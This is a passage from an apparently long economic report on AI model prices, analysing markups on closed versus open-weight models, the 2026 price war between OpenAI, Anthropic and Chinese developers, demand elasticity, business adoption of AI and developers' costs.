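| Annual price fall, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Share due to lower markups | 9% | 37% |
| Share due to cheaper hardware | 21% | 15% |
| Share due to better algorithms | 70% | 48% |

On both tests, better algorithms account for the largest share of the fall in prices, but the share due to markups is very uncertain. For science questions, the 90 per cent interval for the rate of decline is 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold for all models and 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold for open models, so the two rates may not differ.

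The answer depends even more on which models are compared. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model they had data for, the price of a given score on the science test fell 3.8-fold a year overall but only 1.2-fold among open models. By the same arithmetic, 85 per cent of the fall would be due to markups, and algorithms would have got worse, since 1.2-fold is less than the gain from hardware alone. That is hard to believe, so the result from the larger sample probably reflects a changing mix of models.

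The method also assumes that hosts' markups on open models stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 offering some of the same open models. This growth probably pushed hosts' prices closer to cost. If so, competition also caused part of the fall in open models' prices, and the table understates its effect. The table could instead overstate the effect if closed developers improved their algorithms faster than open ones did.

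One sign of competition is that, among models scoring between 40 and 60 per cent on the science test, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while that of open models did not. Better hardware or widely known algorithms should have lowered both.

### The discount on open models

Demirer and colleagues found that open models were priced about 90 per cent lower than closed models with the same measured ability. If hosts of open models charge roughly what it costs to run them, and a closed model of equal ability costs the same to run, then the closed developer is charging about ten times its running cost. This price gap is the most direct evidence that closed developers had large markups in 2025.

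Ten times is probably too high an estimate of the price gap, because the closed model may be better than its score suggests. In the comparison described earlier, open models fall about four months further behind on tests with private questions. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 2.4-fold in four months. Comparing each open model with a closed one of the same true ability would then reduce the gap to about fourfold, a discount of 76 per cent. Closed developers may also have higher costs per token, for example because they keep more chips in reserve to answer quickly.

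The size of the discount also shows that cheap alternatives do not automatically bring down a closed model's price. Demirer and colleagues describe closed models' prices as higher and more stable than those of open models. They also found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models took users mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other developers' models. A company can charge more than its rivals if its customers seldom consider those rivals.

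The discount had shrunk or vanished at the top of the market by late 2026, when Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's markup may have fallen, or Moonshot's model may have been strong enough for Moonshot to charge a markup of its own. K3.1 Pro also costs much more to run than most open models.

### Whether competition took over in May 2024

Du argues that technology drove prices down gradually until May 2024 and that competition then drove them down faster. His evidence comes from a Chow test, which checks whether separate trend lines before and after a given date fit the data much better than a single line. He applied it to the logarithms of 60 prices of well-known models, 16 from before 1 May 2024 and 44 from after. The test statistic was F = 5.74. If the trend had not changed and he had chosen the date in advance, a value this high would have only a 0.5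 per cent chance of occurring (p = 0.005).

But Du ran the test at each possible date and picked the one with the highest F. This makes a high value much more likely to occur by chance, so statisticians use a stricter threshold for such searches. For a test like Du's that searches the middle 70 per cent of a large sample, F must exceed about 5.9 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and his result falls just short. The break may well be real, but the evidence for it is far weaker than p = 0.005 suggests.

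Even if the break is real, we would not know from it alone what caused it. Du names three events: OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4's level of ability from $30 per million input tokens to $5, DeepSeek's V2 entered at $0.14, and GPT-4o mini followed at $0.15, though not until July. GPT-4o and V2 appeared within about a week of each other, so OpenAI had probably settled on a much cheaper model before it could react to DeepSeek's. It may have charged less because GPT-4o cost less to run, because it expected more competition, or both. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* also found a bend in prices around May 2024 and suggested that cheap open models may have forced down the prices of later closed ones, but it did not test this against other explanations.

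The sample could also have produced the break. Du selected the prices by hand and pooled large models with small ones. If small, cheap models became more common in his list after May 2024, the trend would show prices falling faster even if the price of a given ability did not.

Du also divides models into three tiers and finds that prices halve every 1.10 years in the economy tier, every 1.55 years in the middle tier and every 3.59 years in the flagship tier. He concludes that flagship prices follow different rules. But the slow fall in flagship prices is partly a result of how he defines the tiers. He assigns models to tiers partly by price, and a flagship has to cost more than $5 per million input tokens. A top model that launches at $4 counts as mid-tier, so the average flagship price can never fall below $5, however cheap the best models become. His example of falling mid-tier prices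 starts with GPT-4 at $30, which was a flagship by his own rule.

Other parts of Du's analysis conflict with the claim that competition took over. He attributes about 104 per cent of the fall in costs to technology and slightly less than zero to hardware, which leaves nothing for competition. But he counts as "technology" whatever his other variables do not explain. In a related calculation of productivity, he uses the price of a model as the input and its quality as the output, so a company that halved its price by giving up profit would appear to have doubled its productivity. His figures therefore cannot separate the effects of technology from those of competition.

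That productivity measure improved 4.1-fold between the first and last quarters of 2024, but by only 3.5 per cent over the following year. If competition had begun a lasting period of faster price cuts in May 2024, the measure should have kept improving quickly.

### DeepSeek R1 and the price of reasoning

DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of a newcomer undercutting an established developer. It launched at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI charged $15 for the similar o1. Du concludes from the 96 per cent difference that o1's high price came from market power rather than cost, because if cost explained the price, nobody could have sold reasoning profitably at $0.55.

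This assumes that R1 was profitable at that price and that o1 cost no more to run. R1 saves a lot of computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and OpenAI has not disclosed o1's size, so o1 may have cost more. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1 as DeepSeek charged for R1. If o1 cost five times as much to serve, its markup would still be more than five times R1's, so Du is probably right that OpenAI had a lot of market power, even if he overstates it.

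R1 did not end high prices for reasoning models. Du compares the average prices of reasoning models and other models in each quarter. Reasoning models cost 19 times as much as other models in late 2024 and half as much in early 2025, when Du's reasoning price is R1's alone. A quarter later they cost 23 times as much. Customers satisfied with R1's ability could keep paying its low price, while OpenAI continued to charge far more for newer models.

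In Zhu's index, the quality-adjusted price fell by about 14 per cent in February 2025, the first month that includes R1. Without R1, the fall would have been about a third smaller. Models already on sale had almost no effect on the index that month, so their developers had not responded with general price cuts. R1 lowered the quality-adjusted price mainly by being cheap itself. Any response from rivals must have come later, or through the prices of new models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which entered the data in the same month.

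The two other large monthly falls in Zhu's index came mostly from OpenAI. In May 2025 its small GPT-4.1 models accounted for nearly all the fall, and in September GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini accounted for well over half. An established company can therefore lower prices as much as a newcomer can. OpenAI may have released these models because of pressure from R1 and others, but even without it, OpenAI would have had reason to sell small models to customers who could not afford large ones.

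From January to July 2026, the index rose by an estimated 5 per cent, with an interval from a 17 per cent fall to a 32 per cent rise, although there were more developers than ever. More competitors evidently do not guarantee that the typical price of ability keeps falling from month to month.

### The price war of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic changed several prices in the summer of 2026. Martindale (2026), in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, treated the changes as price competition, and Liu attributed them to pressure from China. OpenAI credited its own engineering. The timing and size of the changes provide a partial test of these explanations.

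| Date | Event | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in three sizes | Sol $5 / $30, Luna $1 / $6 |
| Mid-July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 | |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% | Luna $0.20 / $1.20 |
| August | Anthropic makes Claude Sonnet 5's launch price permanent | |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Sol $2 / $10, Luna $0.10 / $0.50 |
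| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 by October |

Luna's price cut in July is the most informative, because OpenAI also published a figure for its costs. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published the day before the cut, describes improvements to its models and to the software that runs them. GPT-5.6 Sol did part of this work by rewriting the code that performs the models' calculations on chips. These and related efforts reduced the cost of serving by 20 per cent, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) then described the price cuts as "passing those gains on to customers".

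By the logarithmic split, a 20 per cent fall in cost explains ln(1/0.8)/ln 5, or 14 per cent, of an 80 per cent fall in price, and a lower markup explains the other 86 per cent. If the new price still covers the cost of serving, the launch price was at least four times the cost of serving at launch. The engineering work may have cut Luna's costs by more than 20 per cent, but to explain the whole price cut, costs would have had to fall by 80 per cent within three weeks of its release.

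OpenAI cut the price of Terra, its middle model, by 20 per cent, in line with costs. It made Sol, its largest, faster but no cheaper. If all three models had the same percentage cost saving, the ratio of price to cost fell by three quarters for Luna, did not change for Terra and rose by a quarter for Sol. On that assumption, OpenAI reduced its markup only on Luna, its cheapest model.

Google was the most likely target of the price cut. Luna's new price was exactly 20 per cent below that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cost $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output. Anthropic's cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost $1 and $5, so OpenAI could have undercut it with a much smaller cut. Willison, a software developer, moved one of his demonstration sites from Flash-Lite to Luna as soon as the price changed.

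OpenAI might have cut Luna's price even without a close rival. A seller with several versions of a product can make the weakest one very cheap to reach customers who would never pay for the best, while keeping the best one expensive. That would explain why only Luna's markup fell. It explains less well why OpenAI launched Luna at $1 and cut the price three weeks later, unless early sales were disappointing, which could itself be a sign of competition.

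Competition from Chinese models is a weaker explanation for the July cut. Kimi K3 had come out two weeks earlier and was 29 per cent cheaper than Sol, its closest OpenAI counterpart. If K3 had been the main reason for the cut, OpenAI would probably have lowered Sol's price first. Smaller Chinese models could have put pressure on Luna's price, although Weinbach thought Luna was already the cheapest option.

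Sol's price did fall in September, when GPT-6 Sol cost 60 per cent less than its predecessor for input and 67 per cent less for output. If it used about as many tokens per task, this was more than enough to undercut K3, so K3 may have contributed to the price cut after a delay. OpenAI attributed the lower prices to improvements in inference and in caching, which lets a model reuse its earlier processing of repeated text (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Outsiders cannot check how much of the fall came from lower costs, because GPT-6 Sol was a new model with unknown running costs.

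OpenAI had also been competing with Anthropic to have the most powerful model when GPT-5.6 came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI's engineering post reported that Sol scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on a test of coding agents, at less than half the cost. Franzen described GPT-6 Sol's price as "Sonnet-class", which suggests it was close to what Anthropic charged for Sonnet 5.

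GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came out on the same day, so neither company could have based its launch price on the other's published one, though each could have acted on what it expected the other to charge. Anthropic did not match OpenAI's price afterwards, and in October Opus 5.5 still cost twice as much as OpenAI's Sol models. The Chinese developer Moonshot then matched OpenAI's price cut by launching K3.1 Pro at exactly Sol's price.

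Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's price after an introductory period but dropped the plan soon after OpenAI's July cuts. The timing fits a response to OpenAI, but it fits a response to K3 almost as well. Customers paid less than they would have under the original plan, but no price index records the cancelled increase because the list price never changed. Studies that measure only price cuts can therefore miss some of the effect of competition.

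Competition explains Luna's July price much better than lower costs do, and the closest rival was American. The evidence for September is more evenly balanced. OpenAI had engineering gains it could pass on to customers, but it also faced Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. A company without close rivals would probably have kept more of those gains as profit.

The price war directly affected only a small part of the market. Zhu found 203 models with list prices in both July and August 2026, and 72 per cent of them cost the same in both months. Most of the benefit went to customers who chose one of the few models whose prices had fallen or who moved to a new release.

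## Whether cheaper models spread AI faster, and whether that feeds research

Falling prices might help research. The usual argument is that cheaper models lead people to use AI more, and that developers put the resulting revenue and experience into better models. If so, a price war could speed up progress at the frontier even though developers earn less on each token. The argument fails if customers buy little more at the lower price, or if the extra money goes to companies that do no research.

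### How strongly use responds to price

Economists measure how much use responds to price with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, and the price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, it buys 141 million tokens and its monthly spending falls from $1,000 to $707. With an elasticity of 1, it buys 200 million and spends the same as before. With an elasticity of 1.5, it buys 283 million and spends $1,414.

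Spending therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 1. Economists call a related effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal. If AI prices follow costs and the elasticity is above 1, halving the computing power needed per token will increase the total computing power people use.

Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of 1.11. Many companies host the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers measured how a host's daily tokens changed when its price did. This avoids comparing different models, which would be misleading because good models tend to be both expensive and popular. Their data included 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter. The estimate was 0.55 when they adjusted only for the date, 1.08 when they also adjusted for differences between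 models, and 1.11 when they added adjustments for differences between hosts and for each model's daily ups and downs. The standard error was 0.22, so the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

The elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. If one host cuts its price and gains tokens only because customers leave another host, the gain raises the estimate even though total use has not changed. OpenRouter's software also sends many requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response does not come from customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues therefore consider a Jevons paradox unlikely in the short run.

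The estimate measures how use responds within days, but a company may need months to build a product that a lower price has made worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues accept that years of falling prices could raise use by much more, and they consider the huge growth in token use consistent with that.

### Whether spending rose as prices fell in 2026

In *Elastic Expectations*, a note for the trading firm Citadel Securities, Flight (2026) argued that the market had started to respond strongly to lower prices. The average price customers paid per token had fallen 40 per cent between the end of June and mid-August. In July, AI spending per employee rose 49 per cent among the 1 per cent of firms that spend most and 9 per cent at the median firm. The spending figures come from Ramp, which handles payments for more than 70,000 businesses.

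The timing weakens this argument. OpenAI did not cut Luna's price until 30 July, so the cut cannot explain July's spending. GPT-5.6 had come out on 9 July, and heavy users may have spent more because they had a better model. August was the first full month at OpenAI's lower prices, and the top 1 per cent of firms then cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Those firms provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

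By Ramp's measure, the price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Businesses would have had to use 69 per cent more tokens to keep their spending constant. Use was growing, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warned that it might not grow enough. Two weeks later, *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reported Citadel Securities' opposing view that total spending was still increasing. One month of cuts by the heaviest users is too little evidence to show which view is right.

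Some companies set a fixed AI budget, so their elasticity is exactly 1 if they spend all of it. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then reportedly capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, according to Fortune (2026). A company at such a cap uses more tokens when prices fall, but the AI developer receives no more money from it.

OpenRouter's figures cover a longer period, from early January to late November 2026. Its customers' paid tokens grew 52-fold while the average price fell 84 per cent, from $0.88 to $0.14 per million, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's annual review. Total spending rose 8.4-fold. If only the price had changed, the growth in tokens would imply a price elasticity of demand of about 2.2.

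But customers were also using AI differently. Agents sent 79 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in November, up from 19 per cent a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent sends the same instructions, files and results to the model again at each step, so its average request in October contained about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a person's. Developers charge less for repeated text, and OpenRouter attributes 33 per cent of the fall in the average price to customers reusing it. The spread of agents therefore raised the number of tokens and lowered their average price, so anyone who calculates an elasticity from these totals will mistake growth caused by agents for growth caused by low prices.

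Spending can also grow quickly without cheaper tokens. Ramp (2026) found that businesses' monthly AI spending quadrupled between February 2025 and February 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter stayed about the same through 2025. Customers were getting much better models for that price, and they seem to have valued that more than a lower price.

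### Why customers leave cheap models unused

Customers care about more than price and test scores. In mid-2025, closed models kept about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens even though open ones cost 87 per cent less, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, by Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* that closed models also took 96 per cent of the revenue.

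Nagle and Yue then calculated what would happen if users of closed models switched to open ones that were cheaper and scored higher. Average spending would fall by more than 70 per cent, and benchmark scores would rise by more than 14 per cent. In a world market of about $35 billion a year, the switch would save users $24.8 billion. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) puts the savings at $20 billion to $48 billion.

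The calculation leaves out the cost of switching. A company adjusts its instructions, tests and surrounding software to the quirks of one model, and has to redo much of that work to use another. Suppose it spends $100,000 a year on a closed model and could save $70,000 a year by switching, but the engineering work would cost $150,000. The savings would take more than two years to cover that cost, and by then the company would probably want a different model.

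Nagle also lists trust, legal liability and ignorance among the likely reasons. A large developer can offer assurances in a contract that don't come with a free download. Some customers don't know about the latest open models, and others wrongly believe that using one makes their data public. A company that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to share its data with anyone.

Closed models may also be better in ways that benchmarks miss, as Demirer and colleagues suggest. If customers stay with closed models out of ignorance, they are wasting money, and better information would spread cheap AI quickly. But if closed models work better for them, much of the estimated $24.8 billion in savings does not exist. Nagle and Yue cannot distinguish these cases, because they judge quality by benchmarks and user ratings. Open models do worse on tests with private questions, so differences in quality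 that benchmarks miss probably explain at least some of the gap.

Demirer and colleagues put open models' share of OpenRouter at about 25 per cent in January 2025, 45 per cent in August and 25 per cent again in December. Their August figure is far above Nagle and Yue's 20 per cent for that summer, so the two teams must have counted differently. Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to popular closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which was cheap and fast. Closed developers can therefore win back customers by selling cheap models of their own.

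Open models grew again in 2026. Chinese models, most of them open, processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, or 53 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). It was the thirtieth week in a row that Chinese models processed more tokens than all other models combined. OpenRouter attributes 28 per cent of the fall in its average price to customers moving to cheaper open models.

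However, OpenRouter is a poor guide to the wider market because it handled only about 1 per cent of world spending on inference in Nagle and Yue's data, and it attracts customers who want to switch between models. Roytburg reported that only 3.6 per cent of businesses that pay through Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. That figure is probably too low, because a company can download a model for free and run it on servers it already rents, without making a payment that Ramp could recognise. It also counts businesses rather than tokens, and a few companies that use agents heavily can account for most of a platform's tokens while most companies use no open models.

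### What limits adoption besides price

Many companies spend so little on AI that lower prices hardly matter to them. The median business that uses AI spends $11.95 per employee a month, while the top 1 per cent spend more than $7,400, according to Ramp's *2026 Summer Business Spending Report* (2026). Halving the price would save the median business about $6 per employee a month, so the price of tokens is unlikely to be what keeps it from using AI for more of its work.

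*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, based on a nationally representative survey by the US Census Bureau. Firms expected this share to reach 22 per cent within six months. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was already 50 to 60 per cent. Of the firms that used AI, 57 per cent did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Most use was therefore still shallow after years of steep price falls, though these figures don't show the reason.

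One likely reason is that tokens are a small part of the cost of using AI. Suppose a model drafts a contract for $0.50 and a lawyer spends $10 worth of time checking it. If the token price falls by 90 per cent, the total cost falls from $10.50 to $10.05, or about 4 per cent. A more reliable model that halves the checking time saves $5 of the lawyer's time, so the total is lower even if its tokens cost several times as much. Cheaper tokens matter much more where software can check the output, as it often can in programming.

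Companies must also fit AI into their existing work. In the later version of their study, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues write that the applications needed to turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy" outside a few industries. They expect AI's economic effect to depend on how fast such products appear and how fast firms change their internal processes. Skill may matter too. Flight noted that spending rose fastest in July among firms that already used AI most, and inferred that firms that know how to use AI respond most strongly when it gets cheaper.

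Price competition can help with some of this indirectly. Startups can afford to try more product ideas when each attempt costs less, and a company can run a model several times and compare the answers. But these gains arrive slowly, and a company worried about security or legal liability may not adopt a model at any price.

### American companies and Chinese models

Security worries are strongest about Chinese models, which are often the cheapest open ones. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use them. The committees' Republican chairs concluded that companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones, and that American developers offer no open model with a comparable mix of price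 and performance. Amazon released Ergo less than two weeks later.

Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer. The committees also examined Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

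The chairs compare this with Huawei. American carriers kept buying its cheap network equipment after a House committee warned about it in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese equipment. The chairs think AI models could be a worse problem, because companies can copy, adapt and rename them until nobody knows where they came from. They also warn that a Chinese model may behave differently from an American one in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and that Chinese developers could start charging once customers depend on them. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

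The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, which is costly but much quicker than rebuilding a phone network. Companies can also keep running the weights they have downloaded, whatever happens to later versions. The chairs accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. But local servers would not remove a hidden flaw in the weights, and of the risks the chairs raise, a low price does least to offset this one.

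The chairs also describe attackers who use Chinese models. Several of South Korea's largest banks were breached in September and October, reportedly by someone using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This argument is about who can download powerful models, since attackers could still download DeepSeek if Airbnb stopped using Qwen.

Supporters of open weights had addressed some of these concerns four months earlier, in the open letter of 24 July. Nvidia and the other signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", including that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. They add that criminals can break into closed models too, and that relying on a few such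 models creates single points of failure.

The letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, but it does not mention China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. It defends open weights in general, so it does not specifically address the fear that a Chinese developer has hidden something in a model. OpenAI and Google signed within days, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The signatories and the committee chairs both propose building more open models in the United States, which would let companies keep the low prices without relying on Chinese developers.

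### Whether more use pays for research

A developer can spend on research only what investors provide and what remains of its revenue after it pays to serve its customers. Suppose again that it sells 100 million tokens at $10 per million, and that serving them costs $4 per million. Its revenue is $1,000, of which $600 is left after serving costs. The table shows what happens when it halves its price to $5, depending on whether its serving cost also halves.

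| Elasticity | Revenue | Left over if serving cost halves | Left over if serving cost stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $707 | $424 | $141 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $600 | $200 |
| 1.5 | $1,414 | $849 | $283 |
| 3 | $4,000 | $2,400 | $800 |

If better engineering lowers cost and price together, any elasticity of demand above 1 leaves more money for research. If a rival forces the price down and the cost does not change, the developer must sell six times as many tokens to keep the $600 it had left for research, which takes an elasticity of about 2.6. With Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 1.11, the amount left over would rise by 8 per cent if cost fell with price, and fall by 64 per cent if cost stayed the same. The price cuts most clearly due to competition are therefore the least likely to pay for research.

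OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, so even if the model cost nothing to serve, OpenAI would need to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same from it. If serving Luna had cost a fifth of the launch price and that cost then fell by 20 per cent, OpenAI would need to sell 20 times as many. It may accept earning less from Luna if the model's users later pay for larger ones.

A single developer can do better than the table suggests by taking customers from its rivals. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew 32 per cent from June to July, and Roytburg reported that the growth seemed to come from a larger market share. That gives OpenAI more to spend on research but leaves its rivals with less. Total research funding rises only if the whole market grows enough, and total sales respond less to price than one company's sales do.

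Much of the extra use may earn frontier developers nothing. If customers had captured Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion in savings, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have lost most of that amount in revenue, and what those customers still paid would have gone mostly to companies that host open models. Some hosts, such as Google and Amazon, also develop models, but many do not. Part of the fall in OpenRouter's prices came from reusing text, which need not hurt developers because repeated text also costs them less to process.

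Developers of open models do not necessarily earn money when people use them. Alibaba earns no fee when Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, and it cannot see where the model fails unless Airbnb reports it. Developers therefore learn less from the use of open models than from the use of closed ones, where they can observe at least some of what their customers do. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing power. Their research depends more on that support than on how many Americans use their models.

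Investors also pay for much of the research at the leading American companies, so expected profits matter as well as current ones. Mills reported that the bank Morgan Stanley sees competition from China as good for AI overall, because cheaper models bring in new customers and increase demand for computing power. But according to Roytburg, it has also warned that up to $300 billion in data-centre bonds could be at risk if token prices fall. Chip makers can profit from a growing volume of cheap tokens even when the companies that train the best models do not. If investors come to expect that, those companies will find it harder to raise money for the next model, even if many people use the current one.

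## Whether people end up paying less

People who say AI is getting cheaper may mean the price of a token, the cost of a finished task, or a household's monthly bill for AI. They may also expect cheap AI to lower the prices of other goods and services. Token prices have fallen the most, but few households buy tokens directly.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, so it costs $1. The price then falls by 80 per cent to $2 per million tokens, but a new way of doing the task takes a million tokens, so the task now costs $2. It would have become cheaper only if token use had grown less than fivefold.

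Agents can easily increase token use tenfold because they resend the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model has processed 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens after n steps. That is 30,000 tokens for five steps and 2.55 million for fifty, so ten times as many steps take 85 times as many tokens.

The discount for repeated text can matter more than developers' advertised prices. In September 2026 Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 at the same $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But as Woolf (2026) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, it cut the price of repeated text from $1 to $0.25. The table applies both sets of prices to the fifty-step task, assuming that a quarter of the new tokens are output.

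| | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 75,000 | $0.75 | $0.75 |
| Output | 25,000 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Repeated text | 2,450,000 | $2.45 | $0.61 |
| Total | 2,550,000 | $4.45 | $2.61 |

The task becomes 41 per cent cheaper, although the two main prices have not changed. Woolf puts the saving at 70 to 75 per cent, reasoning that repeated text makes up 96 to 99 per cent of spending on coding agents. In this example, repeated text makes up 96 per cent of the tokens but only 55 per cent of the cost, because each repeated token is cheap. The saving grows with the length of the job, reaching 62 per cent at 200 steps.

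A higher price per attempt can still mean a lower cost per success if more attempts succeed. If the old $1 attempt succeeded one time in four, a success cost $4 on average. If the new $2 attempt succeeds 19 times in 20, a success costs about $2.11. This helps most when the customer can easily spot a failure, for example by running a program's tests.

### Why the average price stayed flat and then fell

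Demirer and colleagues found that the average price per token stayed flat in 2025. This was probably because customers kept moving to better models. Suppose the best model costs $10 per million tokens, and a year later a model as good as that one costs $1, but a new best model costs $10. Customers who want the best model still pay $10. In practice, programmers mostly chose models near the frontier, while people who used AI for translation or role-play chose much weaker ones.

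Anthropic's customers also switch to new models quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Some customers save money by switching, since Claude Opus 5.5 costs less than Opus 5 did. The figure therefore shows demand for newer models, but not necessarily for more expensive ones.

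The average price fell in 2026. The software company Vercel runs a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. Between April and October, the cost per token on that service fell by 57 per cent, but total spending rose, so customers must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Woolf's explanation is that models are improving faster than they are getting cheaper, so people find more work for them.

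Many companies noticed their total AI bill more than the price. In June, Altman told CNBC that concern about cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far", according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Companies' AI costs were still rising in August while OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices, according to the Swedish article *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* (Stenlund, 2026). These companies aren't paying less, although those that spend more because AI now does more useful work are better off.

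### What households have been offered

Most households use AI through an app that is free or has a fixed monthly fee. The table lists the main changes since 2023 and how each relates to what rivals were doing.

| Date | Change | Relation to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI adds a $20 plan to its free ChatGPT | Set the price that others copied |
| September 2023 and February 2024 | Anthropic and Google start plans at about $20 | Matched OpenAI |
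| May 2024 | OpenAI gives free users GPT-4o | Rivals had strong free models, but GPT-4o was also cheaper to run |
| December 2024 | OpenAI starts a $200 plan | Moved first |
| January 2025 | OpenAI promises free users a reasoning model | Three days after DeepSeek released R1, which was free to use |
| April 2025 | Anthropic starts $100 and $200 plans | Followed OpenAI |
| August 2025 | Anthropic adds weekly limits to paid plans | Blamed very heavy users, not a rival |
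| Early 2026 | OpenAI tests advertising in ChatGPT | Anthropic promised to do the opposite |

The clearest example of a company responding to a rival is OpenAI's release of a free reasoning model in January 2025. OpenAI had already announced the model, o3-mini, but Altman did not announce free access until after R1 came out. R1 may have affected who could use the model more than it affected the release date.

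Competition has not lowered the standard subscription price. Claude Pro still cost $20 a month in late 2026, according to *Anthropic*, Sacra's investor profile of the company. Developers seem to compete on what subscribers get for $20. Woolf notes that the price cuts of 2026 also made subscribers' coding-agent allowances go further.

Companies can also copy a rival's expensive plan, as Anthropic did four months after OpenAI started charging $200 a month. The cheaper plans remain, but a household that wants features in a higher tier can go from paying nothing to paying $240 or $2,400 a year, even if no plan's price has risen.

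Free users have gained the most financially. In March 2023 people had to pay $20 a month to use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, and 14 months later OpenAI offered a better model for free. Some of these users now see ads, which OpenAI has tested in its free tier and in Go, its cheapest paid plan. Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude ad-free. Users who dislike ads can switch, which limits how many OpenAI can show. But OpenAI still has to cover the cost of serving its free users, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026.

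### Whether today's prices are below cost

Cheap AI may not last if developers are selling it at a loss. If the price is below the cost of serving the customer, the developer loses more money with every sale. If the price covers that cost but not research, the developer still loses money overall, but each sale reduces the loss.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed to sell shares to the public, gives outsiders a much better view of its costs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, takes the figures below for the first two quarters from this filing. Sacra covers the third quarter, which Anthropic added a week later.

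| Quarter | Revenue | Computing cost per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | $0.4 billion | $2.51 | Loss |
| 2026, second | $11.6 billion | $0.48 | $974 million profit |
| 2026, third | $17.0 billion | $0.58 | $567 million loss |

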